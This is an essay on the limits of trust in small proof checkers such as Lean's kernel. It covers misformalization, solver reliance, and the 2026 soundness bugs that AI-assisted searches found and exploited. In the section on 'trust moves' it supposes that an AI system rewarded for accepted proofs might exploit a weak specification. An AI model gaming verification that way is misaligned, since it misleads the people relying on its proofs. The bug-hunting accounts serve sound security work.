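# What must still be trusted once the proof checker is small

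## What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and decides whether each step follows the rules of a logic. Such proofs go down to the foundations of mathematics. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check one by hand, but the number of steps makes it a job for a computer. Mathematicians use proof checkers on theorems whose proofs are long or hard to referee, and engineers use them to show that software or hardware meets its requirements.

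AI has changed the scale of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that, by Hales's account, came to 13 million lines and took 11 days to generate. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, so confidence in such a result has to come from the program that accepted it and from whatever that program takes as given.

Most proof checkers are part of a proof assistant, a larger system that helps people and AI systems write proofs. Well-known examples are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. A comparatively small program within Lean, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof.

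### One theorem, from source text to verdict

The software company LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* begins with about the shortest theorem one can write in Lean:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The word after `theorem` is a name. The formal statement, the exact sentence the proof is meant to establish, is between the colon and the `:=`. Everything after the `:=` is the proof, which here is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the fact that anything equals itself.

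Even this line depends on a lot of earlier material. A definition introduces a name and fixes what it stands for. The library that comes with Lean defines the natural numbers, addition and equality. A library is a collection of definitions and proved theorems that later proofs can use. The main one for mathematics, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales. The libraries are built on axioms, which are sentences that the system accepts without proof.

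According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser first turns the characters of a source file into a syntax tree. Then the elaborator, the part of a proof assistant that turns what a person writes into the terms the kernel checks, expands the notation and fills in what the author left out. The line in the example doesn't specify which kind of numbers it is about, and it would be just as readable if it were about integers or real numbers. Since nothing in the text settles this, Lean defaults to the natural numbers, and the statement that reaches the kernel is explicitly about them.

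In the kernel's language, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official textbook, explains that to express an assertion, you write a term `p` of type `Prop` (the type of propositions), and to prove it, you produce a term `t` of type `p`. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, the same kind of work a compiler does when it rejects a program that adds a number to a word.

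The kernel now has two terms, one for the statement and one for the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, lists the checks. The name must be new, and the statement must be a type with no undefined variables. Most importantly, the kernel computes what the proof term proves and compares the result with what the author declared. In the example, `rfl` proves that 1 + 1 equals 1 + 1, but the author declared that 1 + 1 equals 2, so the kernel has to determine whether the two statements are the same once the definitions are unfolded. The library defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Applied to 1 + 1, they give (1 + 0) + 1, which reduces to the successor of 1, and that is the definition of 2. (For speed, the official kernel does arithmetic on numerals by a built-in shortcut, with the same result.) Since the statements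 match, the kernel accepts the proof, and later proofs can use `one_plus_one`. If the author had declared that 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would have compared 2 with 3 and rejected the proof.

### Why the checker can be small

Authors usually prove interesting theorems with tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or carry out routine parts of it. A tactic can be arbitrarily large and unreliable, but it must produce a proof term, which the kernel checks regardless of where it came from. A bug in a tactic can waste its user's time, but it cannot by itself make a false theorem pass. The same is true of a mistake by a language model that writes the proof.

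This arrangement goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who conceived the proof-checking language Automath in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call Automath the first theorem prover that actually worked. Under the de Bruijn criterion, now named after him, proofs may come from any source and by any means, provided that a small program can check them independently. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes the definition from *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* by Barendregt and Wiedijk, who stress that a proof can run to several megabytes while the program that checks it stays small. Anyone who doubts the verdict can write their own checker and run the stored proof through it.

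A complicated product needs a tool to verify it, and then somebody has to verify the tool. Barendregt (2007) argues in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* that the last tool in the chain must be simple enough to stop this regress, which is why the proof checker should be small.

Robin Milner took another approach in the 1970s to save memory. His first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored its proofs, and they filled the memory of a computer that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than a megabyte. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, stored only the theorems and discarded the proof steps. The programming language guards against unproved theorems by making "theorem" a protected data type. The only ready-made values of this type are axioms, and the only operations that produce new ones are the rules of inference. Code elsewhere in the system can call those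 operations but can't create theorems any other way. This confines the creation of theorems to a small module, and Isabelle still uses this design.

De Bruijn-style and LCF systems both confine the logic to a small piece of code. A system that meets the de Bruijn criterion also produces a proof object, which a sceptic can check with a separate program. LCF systems are designed not to produce one, so the sceptic has to trust the small piece of code that ran the proof and the programming language that protects it. Paulson, who built Isabelle, thinks supporters of the de Bruijn criterion overstate this advantage. He asks for proofs that people can read as well, since an independent checker is itself a lot of code.

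When Dvořák (2025) asked Lean's users in *Trusted codebase size* how large its trusted codebase is, the mathematician Floris van Doorn tentatively put the official kernel at 20,000 lines, adding that the boundary between the kernel and the rest of Lean is not sharp. He put two independent checkers, lean4lean and nanoda, at 6,000 to 8,000 lines each, including code for printing results that a minimal checker could omit. The official kernel is larger partly because it includes code to make checking faster. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that Lean 4 extended the kernel with features such as fast arithmetic on big numbers. Other work is done outside the kernel. Before a recursive function reaches the kernel, for instance, the elaborator has to rewrite it into a basic form that is certain to terminate.

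One determined person can write a program of this size. In November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, listed 36 checker entries for Lean proofs, in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Some entries were variants of one another.

The older paper *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proof-carrying code, programs that arrive with a proof that they are safe to run. Its count of everything one had to trust came to under 2,700 lines and covers the checker, the logic and the formal definition of "safe". Counts of kernel lines normally leave out that definition, although a mistake in it would do as much damage as a mistake in the checker.

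### Tools that rely on a solver

Other tools verify programs without using a small kernel to check the result. Two that come up often in work on AI-written code are Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The programmer writes a formal specification alongside the code, stating what may be assumed when a function starts and what must be true when it returns. The tool translates both into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver, typically Z3. The program passes if the solver reports that no counterexample exists.

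Using a solver saves labour. At best, it finds the whole argument, and the programmer writes no proof, only the occasional hint. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a verified result to be relied on. Nothing small normally rechecks the solver's answer, so that base includes both the solver and the translation into formulas. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), a study of hardware for post-quantum cryptography, reports that the solvers Z3 and CVC5 each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code and that neither has been formally verified.

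That study also illustrates how people compare the two approaches. Its predecessor sent 363 queries to both solvers, which never disagreed, but the result held only for the modulus q = 5. The new version proves the core theorems in Lean for every positive q and relies only on the kernel for them, though one concrete instance also relies on Lean's compiler. This comparison mixes two improvements. The result is more general because an argument replaced a finite enumeration, and the kernel accounts only for the shorter list of trusted software. Agreement between two solvers is also useful, for the same reason that a second kernel is.

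### What acceptance means

When a kernel accepts a theorem, it has established that the formal statement follows from the axioms under the given definitions. Lean proofs normally rely on three axioms: that propositions which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends having Lean print the axioms behind a theorem, because any unfinished proof the theorem depends on appears in the list as an extra axiom.

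The same chapter distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only the first. People usually want to know whether a claim in ordinary language is true. Five conditions must hold for the kernel's acceptance of a proof to establish that.

1. The checker is correct. It lets through only what the rules of the logic allow, and the rules do not themselves lead to a contradiction. A fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement is a soundness bug, and Lean's developers fixed one in the official kernel as recently as July 2026, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records.

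2. The axioms and hypotheses hold. An author can declare any sentence as an additional axiom, and the theorem is then worth as much as that sentence. Hypotheses, the conditions written into the theorem itself, need the same scrutiny. Suppose that some natural number is smaller than zero: from this Lean will accept a proof that 1 = 2, and the reasoning is perfectly valid. The kernel does not check whether anything satisfies the hypotheses. In a theorem about a physical machine they may describe how the hardware behaves, which no proof can settle.

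3. The definitions mean what they should. A theorem about prime numbers is about whatever the library's definition of "prime" picks out. Paulson considers this a modest worry in mathematics, where the definitions are mostly given in advance, and a major one for real-world systems, whose fit with any formal definition is inexact. His own complaint is about computer security, where he says researchers have often set up the formal model in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted.

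4. The formal statement matches the claim. Every definition can be right and the sentence built from them still wrong. LambdaClass gives the case of a sorting function with a proof that its output is as long as its input. The theorem is true, but a function that returns the list untouched satisfies it as well. A formal statement that means what the informal claim means is faithful; one that differs in meaning from the claim it was written to express is a misformalization.

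5. What people report or run is what the checker checked. Lean's editor shows a pair of blue check marks beside a theorem even when it depends on another whose proof is missing, so a person who reports the theorem as proved on that basis may be wrong. (Lean's comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the statement, guards against several mistakes of this sort.) With software there is a further step. The kernel checks a theorem about a program in Lean's language, whereas the machine executes what a compiler made of it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* accordingly adds the compiler to the things one must trust as soon as anyone runs the program.

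Shrinking the kernel helps with the first condition and does nothing for the others.

*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper about finite fields, comes with a Lean formalization and a list of what its readers have to trust. The list includes the kernel and the axioms. Two of the axioms are results from earlier literature that the formalization cites without proving, so readers also have to trust that the authors transcribed them correctly. The list also includes the main theorem's formal statement and the four short definitions it uses. The longest entry covers computation. The authors ran 25 small checking programs outside the kernel because some of the finite calculations were so large, which means that Lean's compiler, its interpreter and the arithmetic routines they call must also be correct. The list omits the project's Python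 programs and data because a mistake in them could not have led to a false theorem being accepted.

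## What it means to say that trust moves

A better proof checker helps with only the first of the five conditions, so it is natural to say that trust has moved from the checker to the definitions, the formal statement and the surrounding software. That can mean two different things.

The share claim is that, as the checker improves, the total risk falls but a larger part of what remains comes from other sources. The absolute claim is that the risks from those sources themselves grow. Someone who believes only the share claim should welcome every improvement to the checker and then look for improvements elsewhere, while someone who believes the absolute claim has to ask whether a better checker could leave people worse off.

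### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the five conditions fail independently, each with the probability shown in the table below. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the risk in any real system. A condition's share is its probability of failure divided by the sum of all five probabilities.

| What can fail | Chance | Share of risk | Chance with a better checker | Share of risk |
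|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 1% | 11.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Axioms | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Definitions | 2% | 22.2% | 2% | 24.9% |
| Formal statement | 5% | 55.5% | 5% | 62.3% |
| Surrounding software | 1% | 11.1% | 1% | 12.5% |
| Any of the five | 8.8% | | 7.8% | |

The chance that all five conditions hold is 0.99 × 0.9999 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 91.2%, so the total risk is about 8.8%. A checker one hundred times better lowers the total risk to about 7.8%. The checker's share of the risk falls from about 11% to about 0.1%, and the statement's share rises even though the chance of a wrong statement is still 5%.

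If c is the checker's risk and r is the sum of the other risks, the checker's share of the total is c / (c + r), which shrinks when c shrinks and r stays the same. This follows from arithmetic and requires no evidence about proof checkers, but it is useful for deciding what to work on. In the example, even a perfect checker would leave the total risk at about 7.8%, whereas keeping the original checker and halving the chance of a wrong statement would reduce it to about 6.4%.

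The absolute claim is that r goes up when c goes down. Arithmetic can't establish that, so the claim needs a mechanism and measurements. One possible mechanism is that people who trust the checker read the statement less closely. Another is that an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might exploit the specification once it can no longer exploit the checker. Even a small effect could cancel the gain from a better checker. If the better checker led people to get the statement wrong 6% of the time instead of 5%, the total would be back at about 8.8%.

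### When failures are correlated

The calculation assumed independence. Without that assumption, the same five chances could give a total anywhere from 5% to about 9%. The total is about 9% if no two failures happen together, because the chances then add up. It is 5% if the other failures happen only when the statement is also wrong. In that case, improving the checker does not lower the total, because every proof it wrongly accepted was a proof of the wrong statement. Shares also become hard to interpret, since one bad result can have two causes.

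Correlation matters most when people rely on two safeguards to catch each other's mistakes. Two checkers that each fail 1% of the time will both fail only 0.01% of the time if their faults are unrelated, which is one way to get the hundredfold improvement in the example. If they have the same fault, the second checker adds nothing. Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) describes running one proof checker on several independent combinations of compiler, operating system and processor. Pollack finds it incredible that faults in these platforms would make them all wrongly agree, but a bug in the checker's source code would be present on all of them.

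De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, raise a similar worry about specifications. They argue that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, its programmers change it with the specification in mind, or change the specification in light of the failure. They may carry the same misunderstanding into both, and the proof will then go through. De Millo and colleagues argue that after these revisions the two no longer serve as independent checks on each other, but they do not want anyone to stop revising specifications.

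### Believing a proof that nobody reads

The 1979 paper is better known for arguing that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain the proof to colleagues, referee it, find other proofs, generalize the theorem and use it. It describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. Opinion shifted towards the Americans only after a third group reached the American result by a different proof.

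De Millo and colleagues argue that proofs about programs get no such treatment because they are long, shallow and dull, and nobody will ever read them. People can therefore believe them only as an act of faith. The paper also predicts that an automatic verifier, if anyone managed to build one, would never return "VERIFIED" for a real-life program.

That prediction has failed. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, cites seL4, the core of an operating system, as a real system whose proof covers all its functions. In a later comment on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credits the paper with excellent observations but thinks it set up a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

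Pollack accepts that belief in a proof depends on a social process, but denies that machine-checked proofs are cut off from it. He imagines that someone hands you a file and tells you it proves Fermat's Last Theorem. You first have to decide whether the file contains a correct derivation in the stated logic. Small independent checkers can answer that, and Pollack counts this rechecking as part of the social process. You then have to decide whether the sentence it proves really is Fermat's Last Theorem. No machine can settle this, because it requires comparing a formal statement with an informal one.

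But according to Pollack, you only need to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use in turn, and any outstanding assumptions to settle it. You can skip the lemmas and auxiliary definitions inside the proof, because the checker has already confirmed that the proof uses them as the logic allows.

The main reply to worries about unread proofs is that a short statement is far easier to audit than a long proof. This reply works very well for Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The formal statement takes one line, while Anthropic's proof takes 13 million, and a mathematician can compare the statement with the informal version in a minute. Readers of an ordinary proof have to make the same comparison anyway.

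### When the statement is not easy to audit

The reply works only if the statement is much shorter than the proof, and specifications of real software are often long. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and say that specifications for real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves and can change daily or hourly. Auditing such a specification may be no easier than auditing the program. Even a short statement can also depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

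The number of results is also a problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 articles with new mathematical results, many of them with Lean scripts. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), accepts Lean-verified results but considers this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. His complaint is partly about understanding, which no checker was meant to provide. But someone must still compare each formal statement with the article it accompanies, and 722 comparisons, each in a specialist's field, are a lot of work even if each one is quick.

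The reader may also approve a different sentence from the one the checker accepted. People read text on a screen, while the checker works on an internal structure, and Pollack warns that complicated notation can hide a difference between the text and the structure. He therefore wants every proof checker to support an official syntax that is simple to parse and print.

Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the example of a program that factors numbers. The specification requires the program, given a number C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The specification is weak, meaning that it also admits programs the programmer would reject. The programmer rules out 1, but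 the next version can return −1 and −14.

Anyone who runs the factoring program will soon see the problem, but Smith's other example is more worrying. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith sees no reason to think a proof would have revealed the problem, because the designers would have based the specification on the same model of the world, which left out lunar echoes. A simulation based on that model would also have missed them.

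For this reason Smith wants computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness" and speak of "relative consistency" instead. The proof establishes that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. It does not establish that the model behind them fits the world, and Smith thinks there is no theory of that fit.

### Programs on physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) draws a stronger conclusion in *Program verification*. He argues that people can verify algorithms by deduction because algorithms are logical structures, but they can't verify programs this way because programs are causal models of those structures. A program runs on a physical machine, and our knowledge of physical machines comes from experience and is never certain. He concludes that verification as a generally applicable and completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is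 "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues' *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter from ten verification researchers, replied that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals, because they had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019) gives a quicker refutation. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including a program running on real hardware. So verification is possible, but a proof of that kind is worthless, which shows how much depends on the specification.

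Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, takes a middle position that seems about right. Theorems about programs are theorems about a mathematical model, and they apply to the machine as far as the model fits it. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and nobody concludes that applied mathematics is impossible. Models of computers fit unusually well because people built the machines and understand them. Models of a computer's users and surroundings fit much less well, and Barwise traces many of the bugs in released programs to situations and uses that the designers did not anticipate.

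Fetzer's argument also applies to proof checkers, since they run on physical machines, and Pollack concedes this. He had hoped that believing a machine-checked proof would raise only the same issues as believing an ordinary one, but he admits that the dependence on hardware defeats that hope philosophically. He still thinks formal proof can earn more confidence than conventional proof without being infallible.

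### Evidence on the two claims

Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would stop testing once a proof is finished. The developers of seL4 still test code that its proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, timing, and whether the interface is what they intended. As the share claim would lead one to expect, a study of C compilers that Paulson also mentions found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a compiler with much of its code proved correct.

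Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher and one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, writes in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Neither her observation nor the compiler study supports the absolute claim, because neither shows whether requirements and unverified code got worse when people started verifying the rest.

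De Millo and colleagues made a version of the absolute claim, which they called the Titanic effect. They argued that when designers feel a system is provably right, they remove the redundancy they built in when they understood it less well, so any failure is massive. Their example is Euclid, a programming language designed for verification, whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program. This is decent evidence that trust in proofs can lead people to drop a safeguard, but it includes no data on whether Euclid programs failed more often or more badly as a result.

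But verification could also make specifications better. Smith, despite his doubts about correctness proofs, reports that people who attempt one often discover mistakes in their model because they have to spell it out completely. It is unclear how much of that benefit remains when an AI system writes the proof, since no person then has to work through the specification and notice that something is missing.

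## How far small checkers can be relied on

The illustrative calculation gave the checker a 1% chance of failing, then reduced that chance a hundredfold. In 2026, real checkers faced a much harder test than ever before. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for years people found very few bugs that affected soundness. He explains that AI models then became very good at finding bugs, just as people began using Lean to check large proofs that AI systems had written.

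### Searching for a proof of falsehood

In Lean, the proposition `False` should have no proof. Every statement follows from it, so anyone who gets a checker to accept a proof of `False` can also get it to accept a proof of any other statement. AI systems are well suited to searching for such a proof, because running the checker shows whether an attempt has worked and no expert has to judge it.

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of falsehood in several checkers. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (an independent Lean checker written in Rust), and none in Lean's official kernel.

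An accepted proof of falsehood demonstrates a real fault, no matter who or what found it. The zero is much weaker evidence, because it means only that one model did not find a fault with limited effort, and stronger models have come out since. The counts also can't be used to rank the three systems, because they depend on how hard the model searched each one and on how many features each kernel has to support.

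### The Lean bugs of summer 2026

That search found no soundness bug in the official kernel, but one was fixed about four months later, on July 22. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes from Lean's developer, Lean FRO, a hostile program could use the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

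Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for nearly a century. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's proof was wrong, but Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda.

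De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to the official kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its members. It is nested if its definition places the type being defined inside another data type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel left out a type check when processing some of these definitions. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later, and a follow-up made the kernel stricter about nested definitions in general.

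Nanoda made the check that the official kernel had left out, but it lacked a different check in an unrelated part of its code. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and newer copies of nanoda already included the missing check. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs at once. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel for more bugs with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and de Moura's postmortem lists six fixes for the mistakes they found. In September Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, all reported by Selsam. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime, the software that manages memory and other basic services while a Lean program runs.

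| Fixed | Kind of fault | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Missing type check for nested inductive types | Current version yes, week-old version no |
| By August 1 | Several programming mistakes in the kernel | Yes, all of them |
| September 14 | The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Yes |
| September 14 | The kernel answered "no" where it should have rejected the term | No |
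| September 14 | A memory-management counter in the runtime could overflow | Unaffected, as it does not use Lean's runtime |

Ordinary Lean source code does not trigger any of the bugs in the table. An attacker has to construct the input deliberately, usually by metaprogramming, which means writing programs that run inside Lean and can pass definitions straight to the kernel. Had Kumar's faulty definition gone through the elaborator, the elaborator would have rejected it. So a mathematician who wrote a proof in good faith ran little risk even in July, while someone accepting proofs from strangers ran a real one. (Breitner had not, as of December, seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.)

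After the Collatz episode, some users proposed restricting metaprogramming, which de Moura thinks is misguided. The elaborator is untrusted by design, and an attacker can bypass it by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own. De Moura also expects more bugs, and commented on the episode that "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in a security notice published by Openwall, 2026).

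In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard thinks the phrase "checked in Lean" still has value despite the soundness bugs, but does not settle that a paper is right. His first question about a Lean proof is whether its formal statement matches the informal one.

### Whether a second checker earns its keep

Two days after the fix, Paulson argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that kernels like Lean's contain too much. Nested inductive types were rumoured to have caused the Lean bug, and Paulson pointed out that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from another elaborate feature, pattern matching with recursive functions. In both systems, the rules for these features are part of the kernel and are assumed to be correct.

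Paulson prefers higher-order logic, or HOL, the basis of Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and HOL Light. A HOL kernel contains only a few simple principles, and developers build everything else from them. To get an inductive type, for example, they turn its definition into an operator on sets and take the smallest set that the operator leaves unchanged. The code that does this is outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can make a construction fail but can't introduce a contradiction. Paulson compares the work to breaking rocks and understands why people avoid it. He recommends HOL4 or HOL Light to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and considers Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the best choice. He admits that Isabelle has had more bugs than HOL4 or HOL Light.

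Paulson also thinks that storing proof objects for a second program to check isn't worthwhile. They take up a lot of memory, and he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the Collatz proof.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, contains evidence against this. Nanoda caught all the further kernel mistakes that OpenAI's AI had found by then. This is not quite what Paulson asked for, because Selsam was looking for bugs, and nobody had submitted a false theorem in earnest that only nanoda stopped. But it shows that nanoda would have stopped such a theorem, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to run a second checker.

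De Moura also reads the Collatz episode differently. The proof got past both programs only because of two distinct bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. He concludes that independent checking works as long as people keep both checkers current.

The runtime bug is perhaps the best argument for proof objects, although de Moura's postmortem predates it. Making the official kernel smaller would not have helped, because it would still have run on the same faulty runtime. Checkers that did not use that runtime were unaffected, and stored proof objects can be rechecked with them. An LCF system normally stores no proof for another checker to check.

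Paulson seems to have the better argument about kernel size, and Lean's developers are moving partly towards his position. They are simplifying the logic, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels. Breitner has also written a tool, lean-inductive-models, that can rebuild any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and prove that the result obeys the expected rules. This is much the same work that Paulson recommends. The tool caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from September's comparison bug.

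### Several kernels against an attacker

In a June 2026 presentation, Lean FRO (2026) argued for having many kernels because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone. This depends on how different the kernels are. Lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ code. According to its description in Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, it probably shares some bugs with that code and isn't really independent, and it did share the nested-type bug. Nanoda is a separate implementation in another language, but it still had one of the September bugs. The developers believe lean4lean does not have that bug.

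Multiplying 1% by 1% also fails when an attacker chooses the proof, because it assumes that a proof runs into each checker's faults by accident. The Lean Language Reference notes about the Collatz case that a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers. The attacker's success then depends on whether each checker has any exploitable bug at all. If three kernels each have an independent 50% chance of having one, an attacker who can find all the bugs and combine them in one proof will beat all three 12.5% of the time. The second and third kernels help a lot, but much less than the first calculation suggested.

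In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena ran each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all the invalid proofs, while several less established checkers accepted at least one. The developers add past exploits to the test suite, so a perfect score is good evidence that a kernel lacks the known bugs but only modest evidence that it lacks unknown ones.

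Using more kernels does not check what a statement means. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) submitted a proof of a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, and all six kernel checks accepted it.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

Tests and rival implementations can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. To show that, someone has to prove that the checker never accepts a proof of a false statement.

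In a less ambitious first attempt, on July 30, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in a small, separate system for set theory. Each proof it accepted would have come with its own justification, though this would have established nothing about the checker in general. The modified checker got through a sizeable part of mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up. Lean-inductive-models is a by-product of that attempt.

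His next kernel, con-leche, comes with the general proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes it as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions and theorems in a development. A model interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of its type's set. A proposition with a proof therefore corresponds to a set with at least one member, and `False` corresponds to the empty set. Con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`, because the empty set would then need a member.

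The verified kernel executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel on mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so verification did not make it slow. It declines some inputs, neither accepting nor rejecting them. In the Arena it declined three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, which is inconvenient but doesn't let anything false through. After Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people who wanted to check it turned to con-leche.

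The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. In practice this is a small worry, because other kernels can check the same proof. The Arena uses the con-leche development as one of its tests, and nanoda accepts it.

The compiler and the runtime are a bigger worry. As with any program verified in Lean, the theorem does not cover the compiled machine code, or the runtime and large-number arithmetic library that this code uses. Lean 4.34.0 stopped supporting older versions of the arithmetic library GMP because their bugs could lead Lean to unsound results. That same month, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, used a fault in Lean's low-level code for cutting up strings to make a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear with blue check marks, although the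 kernel's logic was sound. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, the compiled version of the string function did not match its definition in the logic.

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's would have the same bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected against such bugs. It is less well protected against a mistake in the consistency proof, because both kernels depend on it. Nanoda is a more useful second check against that kind of mistake.

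Lean now ships with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and one command checks a proof with all four and the official kernel. De Moura expects a third verified kernel within months, when Carneiro and others finish the proof for lean4lean. Because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel, that proof should also reveal a good deal about the official kernel's design.

### Why the assumptions cannot reach zero

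Con-leche's consistency proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Another proof in Lean could not simply drop this assumption. If Lean could prove, with no further assumption, that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts `False`, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can do that.

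The set theory is ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics, together with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the operations ZFC provides cannot reach them from anything smaller. A model of Lean needs such large sets to interpret Lean's endless hierarchy of universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. Con-leche follows a model that Carneiro had already built in this set theory.

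Hales reassures mathematicians by citing a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ZFC into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. Later work established that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when this extended set theory is. That doesn't guarantee that they prove the same theorems. ZFC is consistent exactly when ZFC plus the false-looking axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is, but if ZFC is consistent, only thechosen axiom lets the second theory prove that it isn't. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. So a mathematician who accepts inaccessible cardinals has no additional reason to doubt Lean's logic on, say, Fermat's Last Theorem.

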